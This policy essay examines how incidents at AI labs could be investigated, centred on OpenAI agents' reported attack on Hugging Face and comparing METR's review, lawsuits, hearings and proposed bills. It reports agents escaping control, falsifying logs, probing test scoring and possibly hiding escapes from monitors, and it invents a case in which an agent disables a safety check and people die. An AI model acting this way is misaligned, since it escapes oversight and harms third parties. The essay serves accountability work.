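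The narrow scope was partly reasonable. Three researchers who specialise in AI behaviour were well qualified to work out what the agents had done, but much less qualified to question executives about a decision to restart. The Hillsborough Panel also did one job well and left others to the inquests that followed, but in this case nobody had arranged any follow-up.

### Redactions and the next invitation

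OpenAI commented on drafts four times before publication. Wijk and colleagues responded by correcting mistakes and changing structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property for both restrictions. The team state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

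British inquiries also send warning letters inviting comments before publication, but the chair decides what to change. In this case, the company under investigation had the final say over any information that was not already public.

The team also admit in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that the three of them knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming.

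The investigators' defence is convincing on the main facts. They reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and that agents had falsified parts of the records the team were reading. Investigators who wanted to please their host would have played this down. The pressure to please is more likely to have affected how sharply they criticised gaps in the data, or which limitations they put first, and a reader cannot tell where it did. Ernest May saw a similar pressure on the 9/11 Commission's staff.

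METR is in a more difficult position than those staff were, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and any of them can refuse the next visit. METR took no fee, so it did not have the foreclosure consultants' reason to be lenient, but its need for access gives it another. The team also call the exercise "an excellent precedent", which is partly a judgement on their own work.

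They could have protected their independence by refusing the terms, but nobody else was in a position to insist on better ones that July, so the likely alternative was OpenAI's account alone. Given that, accepting seems right to me, so long as nobody treats the result as a full inquiry.

### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could. The model produced more than a thousand pages.

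Some of the resulting problems were ordinary mistakes. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another time, it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The other problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The team found that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and one failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The team noticed no lies in the summaries but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

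A judge would not knowingly let a suspect's colleague summarise the witness statements, and using an OpenAI model to process OpenAI's records created a similar conflict of interest. A model from another company would have removed the most obvious conflict, but OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. The team thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

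The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but better falsifications would have been harder to find. South Yorkshire Police's edited statements caused a similar problem, but the Panel could compare them with the unedited versions, which survived on paper.

### Letters from Congress

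On 9 September two senators from opposite parties wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked him to explain by 24 September whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had provided data from such a limited period. His letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the one-week figure was right in substance.

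Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he sent 16 questions, and itself calls the METR and Redwood investigation incomplete. Hawley complained that the investigators could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He set a deadline of 1 October for internal communications, incident records, source code and the agreements governing the outside investigators' work. The agreements would be the most useful, because they would show exactly what OpenAI had reserved the right to withhold.

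Hawley also wrote that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. The outage on 4 July makes this plausible, but Hawley made the claim before the documents were due and before anyone outside OpenAI had examined what the company knew.

His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his own deadline. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents. Hawley repeatedly called for his preferred remedy, holding AI developers to the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. He may be right about liability, but he was proposing a remedy before the evidence was in, which is the order that worried Posner. The hearing ended without agreement on what to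 do next.

If OpenAI replied to Hawley, neither side seems to have published the reply. House members led by Representative Greg Casar did get a reply to questions they sent in August. According to a follow-up letter from Casar's office, OpenAI referred them to its conference presentation, its blog post, technical reports, and the METR and Redwood assessment. OpenAI thus answered legislators partly with an assessment that had left out its safeguards and managers. METR cannot control how OpenAI uses its work, but a narrow investigation can leave the public worse informed if it makes a broader one seem unnecessary.

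None of these letters was a subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers, and with them the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. Hawley will presumably lose his chairmanship then, while Blumenthal and Casar will be in the majority. They may or may not use that power on OpenAI. Most of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson list for late November concern Nvidia, the chip company, and its chief executive. Unlike a commission with fixed terms of reference, a legislature can drop an investigation because a bigger story has come along.

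### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general could demand evidence immediately. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in August. His office's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), describes the subject of the investigation as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", a claim that an investigation would normally have to establish first.

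California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company that goes beyond the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was looking forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

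Bonta sued about seven weeks later, on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

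If the number is right, it bears on whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR had wanted any investigation like this to ask that question, but the agreement with OpenAI left it out. An official with legal powers got a total but says he did not get the details, so those powers had not yet produced much more than the number.

The lawsuit also covers OpenAI's efforts to prevent a repeat, another subject METR could not examine. Bonta alleges that on 20 September, after the company tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. He says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

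OpenAI disputes the overall picture. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and had published "detailed technical and independent reports" (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The METR and Redwood report is therefore now part of the company's defence as well as its answer to Congress.

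Bonta is now a party to a dispute and has a party's incentives. He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates, the surrender of any profits from the practices he objects to, and penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation he proves. If the case reaches trial, his lawyers may obtain records and testimony that no invited researcher could. If it settles, the public may be left with an untested accusation and a denial, much as the settlement in *Bates* left open who had known about Horizon's faults. Meanwhile, OpenAI's lawyers have a new reason to be careful about what the company shares with anyone.

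### Other governments and regulators

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency can demand documents and testimony, and by looking at several companies it could find out whether OpenAI's problems are unusual, as Bonta's suit implies, or common, as Pusateri says. But it normally investigates in private, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case, agrees a settlement or publishes a study.

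Australia's parliament held a hearing on 6 October. The country has a direct interest because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents caused incidents on Australian government websites, among other places. Australian parliamentary committees can summon people in Australia, but they have no practical way to compel an executive who stays in California. Sir Wyn Williams had the same problem in his British inquiry, because the Post Office's former general counsel was in Australia. This may be the most important limit on any examination by a country without a major lab, because the decision-makers and their records are nearly always abroad.

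### Evidence from outside the lab

Some evidence about AI labs does not depend on their cooperation. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. Its investigators thought the agents were looking for material such as the test's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. They had better evidence of the agents' aims because they could read the agents' recorded reasoning. But others can compare Hugging Face's record with OpenAI's account, even if Hugging Face also had reasons to present its own security in a good light.

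Outside researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI's agents over several weeks. Senator Blumenthal's office cites the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off access. If the researchers are right, the company had a warning before the period it chose for METR to investigate. Blumenthal therefore had the kind of clue that the Australian senators lacked on Robodebt, and he used it to ask a specific question about June.

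Government testers can examine a released product without asking the company for anything. Senator Maggie Hassan had GAO, Congress's audit office, covertly test whether four widely used AI systems would help someone plan a terrorist attack. All four did, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, although GAO said the details were not novel. GAO published a 61-page report that includes the companies' responses. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, plans hearings on AI risks.

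GAO's method gave the labs no control over the scope or the evidence, but it works only on products that customers can buy. A covert customer could not have tested the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because it was never on sale. Testing also shows what a product does without explaining why the company released it in that condition.

### Two accounts of OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

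OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, security or the company's finances. They also concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI published a summary of these conclusions but no full report.

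The summary does not set out the evidence for and against Altman, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the lawyers were, or whether "a breakdown of trust" describes a clash of personalities or a chief executive who misled his directors. The directors who oversaw the review had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, so a finding that he should have stayed away would have contradicted their own first decision.

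More details came out because of a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who had voted to remove Altman. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also said that much of the supporting material had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

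This testimony helps both sides because it shows that the accusation was serious and detailed but had a narrow basis. Neither point was clear from OpenAI's summary, and the public had to wait nearly two years to learn them through *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by the head of a rival AI company. His lawyers asked the questions that suited his case, and the lawsuit was never meant to decide whether the board had been right.

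### A royal commission about policy

South Australia has set up a royal commission on AI, with three commissioners. Unlike the inquiries in the earlier sections, it is a policy inquiry in Ireton's terms, concerned with how the state should respond to AI. It is not investigating a particular event or judging any institution's conduct. Its terms of reference also exclude cyber security, so it could not examine most of what people want to know about the attack on Hugging Face.

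That is not a criticism, but nobody should treat its existence as evidence that a government is already investigating the labs.

### The terms compared

| Examination | Who set the scope | Power to compel evidence | Who paid | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI and the investigators, with dates set by OpenAI | No | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI | A report, after OpenAI's redactions |
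| Senator Hawley | Hawley | Not by letter | The public | His demands and one hearing |
| California | The attorney general | Yes | The public | An untested legal complaint |
| Federal Trade Commission | The agency | Yes | The public | Confirmation that the investigation exists |
| Australian parliament | Parliament | Only within Australia | The public | A hearing |
| GAO's covert tests | GAO, at a senator's request | Not needed for products on sale | The public | A report with the companies' responses |
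| WilmerHale | OpenAI's board | No | OpenAI | A summary written by OpenAI |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | The parties and the judge | Yes, through the court | The parties | Court filings and testimony |

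## Which kind of inquiry would suit an AI lab

California has legal power over OpenAI but says it has received little useful information. METR and Redwood were allowed into the company's offices but had to accept its terms. Since July, researchers and members of Congress have proposed several ways to improve on these arrangements. None has become law, and any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse.

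### Proposals for an investigator

In a September article in The Guardian, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Its investigators could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They model it on the NTSB, for which airlines must preserve wreckage and records. To give the labs some protection, an investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would be limited to that incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a lab did not face several investigations at once.

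An inquiry's usefulness would depend a lot on what triggers it. If the trigger were serious harm outside the company, the outage inside OpenAI on 4 July would not have set off an inquiry. An investigator might have helped most at that point, a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would provide most of this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the bill's five-member board could issue subpoenas but not regulate, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also study failures of government oversight and near misses, which people could report to it anonymously. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them.

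On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability, its members would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and a majority of them would have to approve each investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would also publish its criteria for choosing incidents.

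Neither report mentions a subpoena power, so the bill probably doesn't contain one. Senators had already heard the case for one in January 2024, while discussing the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told them a subpoena was a "basic and useful mechanism" where a company has profits to protect, though another witness disagreed.

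Placing the board within CISA is also a weakness. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the earlier board's members. A statute would protect the new board better, but the board might still have to examine CISA's own advice, because CISA tells other agencies how to protect their networks.

Both bills are also about cyber incidents. If a model helped someone make a poison, neither board would clearly have jurisdiction.

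METR published the most detailed account of the technical work an investigation would involve in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Investigators would establish which models had misbehaved, under what conditions, and whether they had deceived people, worked together or been willing to do worse. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a particular round of training had rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave it much less than this in August, and METR had no power to demand more.

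By contrast, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). The commission would make its first report within six months and would ask what the federal government should do, what developers and the businesses that use their models should be responsible for, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. Like South Australia's royal commission, it would examine policy rather than a particular incident.

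Baird's own precedent shows a risk in this approach. She ran the Markle Foundation in 2002, when its task force spent six months designing a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information. She says the 9/11 Commission later incorporated the task force's recommendations. The plan may well have been good, but by her dates it existed before the Commission began work, the order of events that worried Posner.

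### The FRONTIER Act's assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on private assessors who would already know a lab if something went wrong there. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require a lab with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. About five companies meet those thresholds, according to the Canary Institute post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

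The assessor would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report simultaneously to the lab and a new under secretary of commerce, and describe any limits on what it could see. The lab could black out trade secrets and security details before publication, but the under secretary could review a redaction that looked too broad, a check OpenAI did not face in August.

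A lab of any size that trains a sufficiently large model would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, which includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The under secretary could then order an extra assessment at one of the largest labs.

The Canary Institute objects in a post that "the reporting desk has no detectives". The report to the under secretary need only give the date, the reason the incident counts and whether it arose from the lab's own use of the model, unless later regulations require more. The bill gives officials no subpoena power to follow it up. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because an assessor in an ordered assessment could examine a great deal. But the lab would have hired that assessor, and the bill does not stop the under secretary from choosing the firm that had previously approved the lab's safeguards. Smaller labs would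 have no assessor.

The incident-reporting section also does not require a lab to preserve the model, its logs or its managers' messages. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill does require labs and assessors to keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, but those records help only if the assessor had asked about the relevant issue beforehand.

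The bill also does not protect whistleblowers, although an earlier draft did. An employee could confidentially tell the under secretary about an incident but would gain no new protection against dismissal. This could matter as much as the lack of subpoenas, because outsiders often need a clue from an insider to know what to ask for.

Two other bills deal with related problems but would not create an investigator. The AI Kill Switch Act would require labs to be able to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious incidents, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers lack the capacity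 and security clearances to replace the government.

| Proposal | Who would investigate | Power to compel evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | A federal body of experts | Yes | An article |
| Markey's bill | Five members, confirmed by the Senate | Yes | Introduced in September |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | None reported | Introduced on 18 November |
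| METR's outline | Independent researchers | No | OpenAI agreed to a narrower version in July |
| Baird's commission | Politicians, experts, developers and others | None mentioned | An article |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessors whom the labs hire | A right of access at the largest labs | Introduced in July |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats will take over the main committee in January (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Trahan is a Democrat, so a reintroduced version would have a sponsor in the new majority, as would Markey's bill in the Senate.

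Congress may also investigate by itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

### What makes a lab hard to investigate

Investigators of AI labs need a legal right of access to evidence even more than air crash investigators do. When an airliner crashes, the wreckage may lie in a public field, and air traffic controllers have their own recordings. An AI lab keeps the model, the logs of the model's actions, the training data and the staff's messages on computers it controls. Victims such as Hugging Face see only what happened on their own systems.

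A lab can also alter or withdraw a model within days, and may be right to if the model is dangerous. Investigators then need an exact copy of the old version, along with the instructions and tools it had at the time. Keeping a copy costs little compared with training the model. It also lets investigators repeat the events thousands of times while changing one detail at a time, which is impossible after a plane crash. METR would also like to retrain models without some of their training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would be expensive for the largest models, so a board would probably have to use smaller ones.

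Rerunning a model doesn't perfectly reconstruct what happened, though. The Canary Institute's post points out that a lab trying to stop escapes might accidentally teach a model to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Such a model might also behave well when investigators rerun it.

The agents' logs are too long for people to read, so investigators will need AI to search them. METR and Redwood used the lab's own model for this. Investigators could instead run an openly available model on their own computers, compare its results with those of another company's model, and have people read a random sample to check for anything both models missed. The managers' emails and chat messages are a much smaller problem, because lawyers have handled large collections of those for decades.

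Labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A rival could save billions of dollars with a stolen model, and a detailed public account of how an agent broke into a hospital could help someone repeat it. But a lab can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing decision. The FRONTIER Act would allow restrictions on note-taking and copying during the annual audits it requires of large labs. Those restrictions are sensible for protecting the model itself, but they would make it hard for an investigator to compare hundreds of messages over several months. The bill has a better rule for licensed assessors, on whom labs could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions.

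Few experts both know enough about these systems and have no ties to a lab. METR, for example, has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A board that excluded everybody with such experience would struggle to understand the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even specialists find it hard to design tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. A board would therefore need well-paid permanent staff, and it could borrow people from universities and government laboratories, as RAND recommended for the NTSB. Baird mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department as one possible source.

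### An invented incident

Suppose an American lab sells an AI agent that maintains software, and a company that runs ambulance dispatch for two counties uses it. One night a safety check keeps rejecting an update the agent is trying to install, so the agent switches the check off. Dispatch fails for six hours and three people die waiting for an ambulance.

Four months earlier, an engineer at the lab had written that the model switched off checks in 3% of internal tests. Two managers discussed this on a call, and nobody took minutes. The lab released the model a week later. Nobody outside the lab knows about the engineer's message.

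In the first week, the most urgent job is to find out whether the agent could do the same to other customers. A specialist board with permanent staff could order the lab to preserve the model and its records on the first day, then compare the lab's logs with the dispatch company's. Within a few days it would probably know that the agent had switched off the check, and it could warn other customers even if it didn't yet know why. A board that had to vote before starting, as under the ROOT CAUSE Act, might lose some of that time.

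A judge-led inquiry would not have started by the end of the first week, and in the United States Congress would probably have to create it first. A congressional committee could invite the lab's chief executive to a public hearing almost at once, but he would say, perhaps truthfully, that the company was still investigating. The families' lawyers could demand that the lab keep its records and ask a court to enforce this, but they would not see those records for months.

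In the first year, the board would run the preserved model repeatedly and might trace the behaviour to training that had rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles. It could then check whether other labs trained their models the same way. In interviews, the engineer might mention the warning. The board would probably report that the lab handled warnings badly, but given its purpose, it would have little reason to find out which manager had decided to go ahead.

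A judge could investigate that decision. Holmes finished her Robodebt inquiry in under eleven months, so a judge with similar powers could plausibly have questioned both managers and compelled them to hand over their messages within a year. The judge would also ask how many warnings they had received. If the engineer's message was one of 400, and the managers had ordered a fix that seemed to work, releasing the model might have been a reasonable mistake. But the judge would need help with the technical evidence, and a manager who feared prosecution could use the constitutional right to refuse to answer.

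Public hearings before a congressional committee would be quicker but less thorough. If the engineer contacted a committee member, the committee could subpoena the message, and it might be national news that evening. The managers would then have good reason to be cautious, and committee members with only a few minutes each for questions would have trouble finding out what had happened on the call. A commission with its own counsel could question the managers thoroughly, though it would take longer to set up.

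The families' lawsuit would probably still be at an early stage. The lab might ask the court to dismiss the case, and the parties could spend months arguing over which documents the lab had to disclose. But the dispatch company would also be a defendant, so it would have a strong reason to prove that the lab had known about the problem. It could request every internal record of the model disabling a safety check, which would include the engineer's message even though nobody outside the lab knew it existed.

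After the first year, the lawsuit might produce the most detailed questioning, because each side's lawyers could spend a whole day with each manager under oath. The lab would have a good reason to settle before a trial made the answers public. Neither company would want to ask whether an AI agent should have been able to change an emergency system at all, since both made money from that arrangement.

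By then the judge might have published a report that named the people responsible, but she would have no further role if another lab's agent caused a similar failure. The specialist board would still exist and could recognise the pattern. The committee might have a new chair with different interests.

If the harm had come from the model's advice rather than its access to a computer system, the first week would go much worse, because the boards in Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act might have no authority to act and the lab might be the only organisation able to preserve the evidence.

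### A technical board first, a public inquiry second

In the invented case, a specialist board would do best in the first week, but establishing what the managers knew would need compelled testimony. It makes sense to use both a board and a public inquiry, starting with the board, which would preserve the evidence, warn other users and publish a technical account within a few months. If the records suggested that somebody with power over the release had known of the danger, a public inquiry with powers of compulsion would then examine the managers' decisions.

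This order would shorten the hearings. The inquiry could start from the board's factual report and call witnesses mainly on disputed facts, as Ireland's auditor suggested for tribunals. Managers would also find it harder to blame a mysterious technical fault if the board had already shown how to reproduce it.

The main difficulty is that engineers may say less to the board if they expect a public inquiry to follow. The law could let the board give the inquiry documents, logs, test results and the preserved model, but not its interviews. The inquiry would then have to summon the engineers itself. Some would still be guarded, and the inquiry would repeat some of the board's work. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because the families would otherwise be left with a report that left out who had made the decision.

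The inquiry would also need permission to reopen the board's technical findings. If the board had described the failure as a flaw in training, an inquiry that accepted this might treat the managers' decision as a minor detail. An expert adviser with no ties to the lab or the board could help the chair notice such problems. Because the findings could end careers, the chair should be a retired judge or senior lawyer, and warning letters would be worth the delay. The engineer who wrote the message would need her own lawyer, since the lab might want to suggest that she had not made the danger clear.

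The second stage might never happen, because politicians may have lost interest by the time the board reports. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a published decision on whether to hold it, with reasons, within 60 days of any board report on a fatal incident. Most incidents would not need a second stage. Holding a public inquiry every time an agent escaped from a test would be expensive and would soon exhaust the supply of experts.

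Markey's bill would come closest of the current proposals to providing the first stage, although its remit would need to extend beyond cyber incidents. The board could use the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reports to decide what to investigate. None of the proposals would provide the second stage, and Baird's commission could not easily do so because she wants AI developers among its members.

The investigator should also be separate from anyone who approves models. If the NSA had cleared the dispatch agent for release under Gottheimer's bill, or a Commerce Department official had licensed the assessor who approved the lab's safeguards, the inquiry would have to examine some of the government's own work.

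### Investigators who benefit from the remedy

METR urged labs in July to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations, and in August it carried one out. It is among the few organisations that can do this work, so it would gain access and influence if labs took its advice. If a law required labs to hire outside assessors, METR could also apply to be one and be paid for the work. In May it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from the major labs deliberately acted against their users' intentions, a count that also supports its case for more investigations.

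None of this makes the count wrong. People who study these incidents are likely to be the first to notice how common they are, and METR addressed its July proposal to companies, not legislators. METR took no fee from OpenAI, and its team disclosed the free model use and their need for good relations with labs. The team could not assess OpenAI's planned fixes, so they had less opportunity to shape their findings around a remedy.

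METR's July outline would remove that separation by having investigators also judge whether a lab's planned fixes would work. They would know a lot about the fixes, but an organisation that sells or campaigns for outside testing may be too ready to find a lab's own testing inadequate. Publishing the findings on the cause first, then having a different team judge the proposed fixes, would be safer.

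Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the FRONTIER Act's model of licensed assessors and campaigns for it, says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI labs. This is a good answer to the suspicion that labs are paying for its support. Fathom's reputation is still tied to the model, so someone else should judge whether the assessors do a good job. The bill would give that task to GAO, which would report every year on the assessors' independence and whether there were enough of them.

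The assessors would have a more direct conflict, because each lab would choose and pay its own. The consultants in the foreclosure review had the same arrangement. The FRONTIER Act bans any financial interest between the lab and the auditor for the separate annual audit, and bans payment that depends on the result. It leaves the detailed conflict rules for licensed assessors to the under secretary. Even strict payment rules would not stop an assessor from hoping that the lab would renew its contract.

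Under the licensing rules, an assessor would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and could show that the failure happened because the lab hadn't carried out the fix. This would encourage careful work before an incident, but it would also encourage long lists of recommendations, so that one of them would cover whatever went wrong. After an incident, the assessor would have a strong reason to conclude that the lab had ignored its advice, so it shouldn't be the investigator.

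The bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work or be unable to get insurance. But this protection would remove one of the ordinary penalties for carelessness, so the other safeguards would have to be stronger.

The government could assign assessors to labs and pay the assessors from a levy. This would be a modest change, because the bill already makes large labs pay fees for a public register. The government could also require a different firm to assess a lab after any serious incident, and ban assessors from selling a lab the improvements they had recommended. There may be too few qualified firms at first to rotate them often, which is another reason to have a public board with its own staff.

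Labs also have a stake in the rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan commentary, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists are backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. Baird takes the industry's calls for regulation as a sign that the danger is serious, since companies rarely ask for rules.

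She may be right, but OpenAI could also have commercial reasons to like this bill. It would replace state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with a single federal system, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also let the largest labs hire their own assessors instead of facing a federal investigator with subpoena power. State attorneys general would keep their powers under general laws, such as consumer protection laws, so they could still investigate the labs.

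Legislators still need the labs' help, because a rule about preserving models will fail if the people writing it don't understand how labs store them. The labs could give that evidence in public, where engineers and rival experts could correct it, without having a vote on who investigates them.
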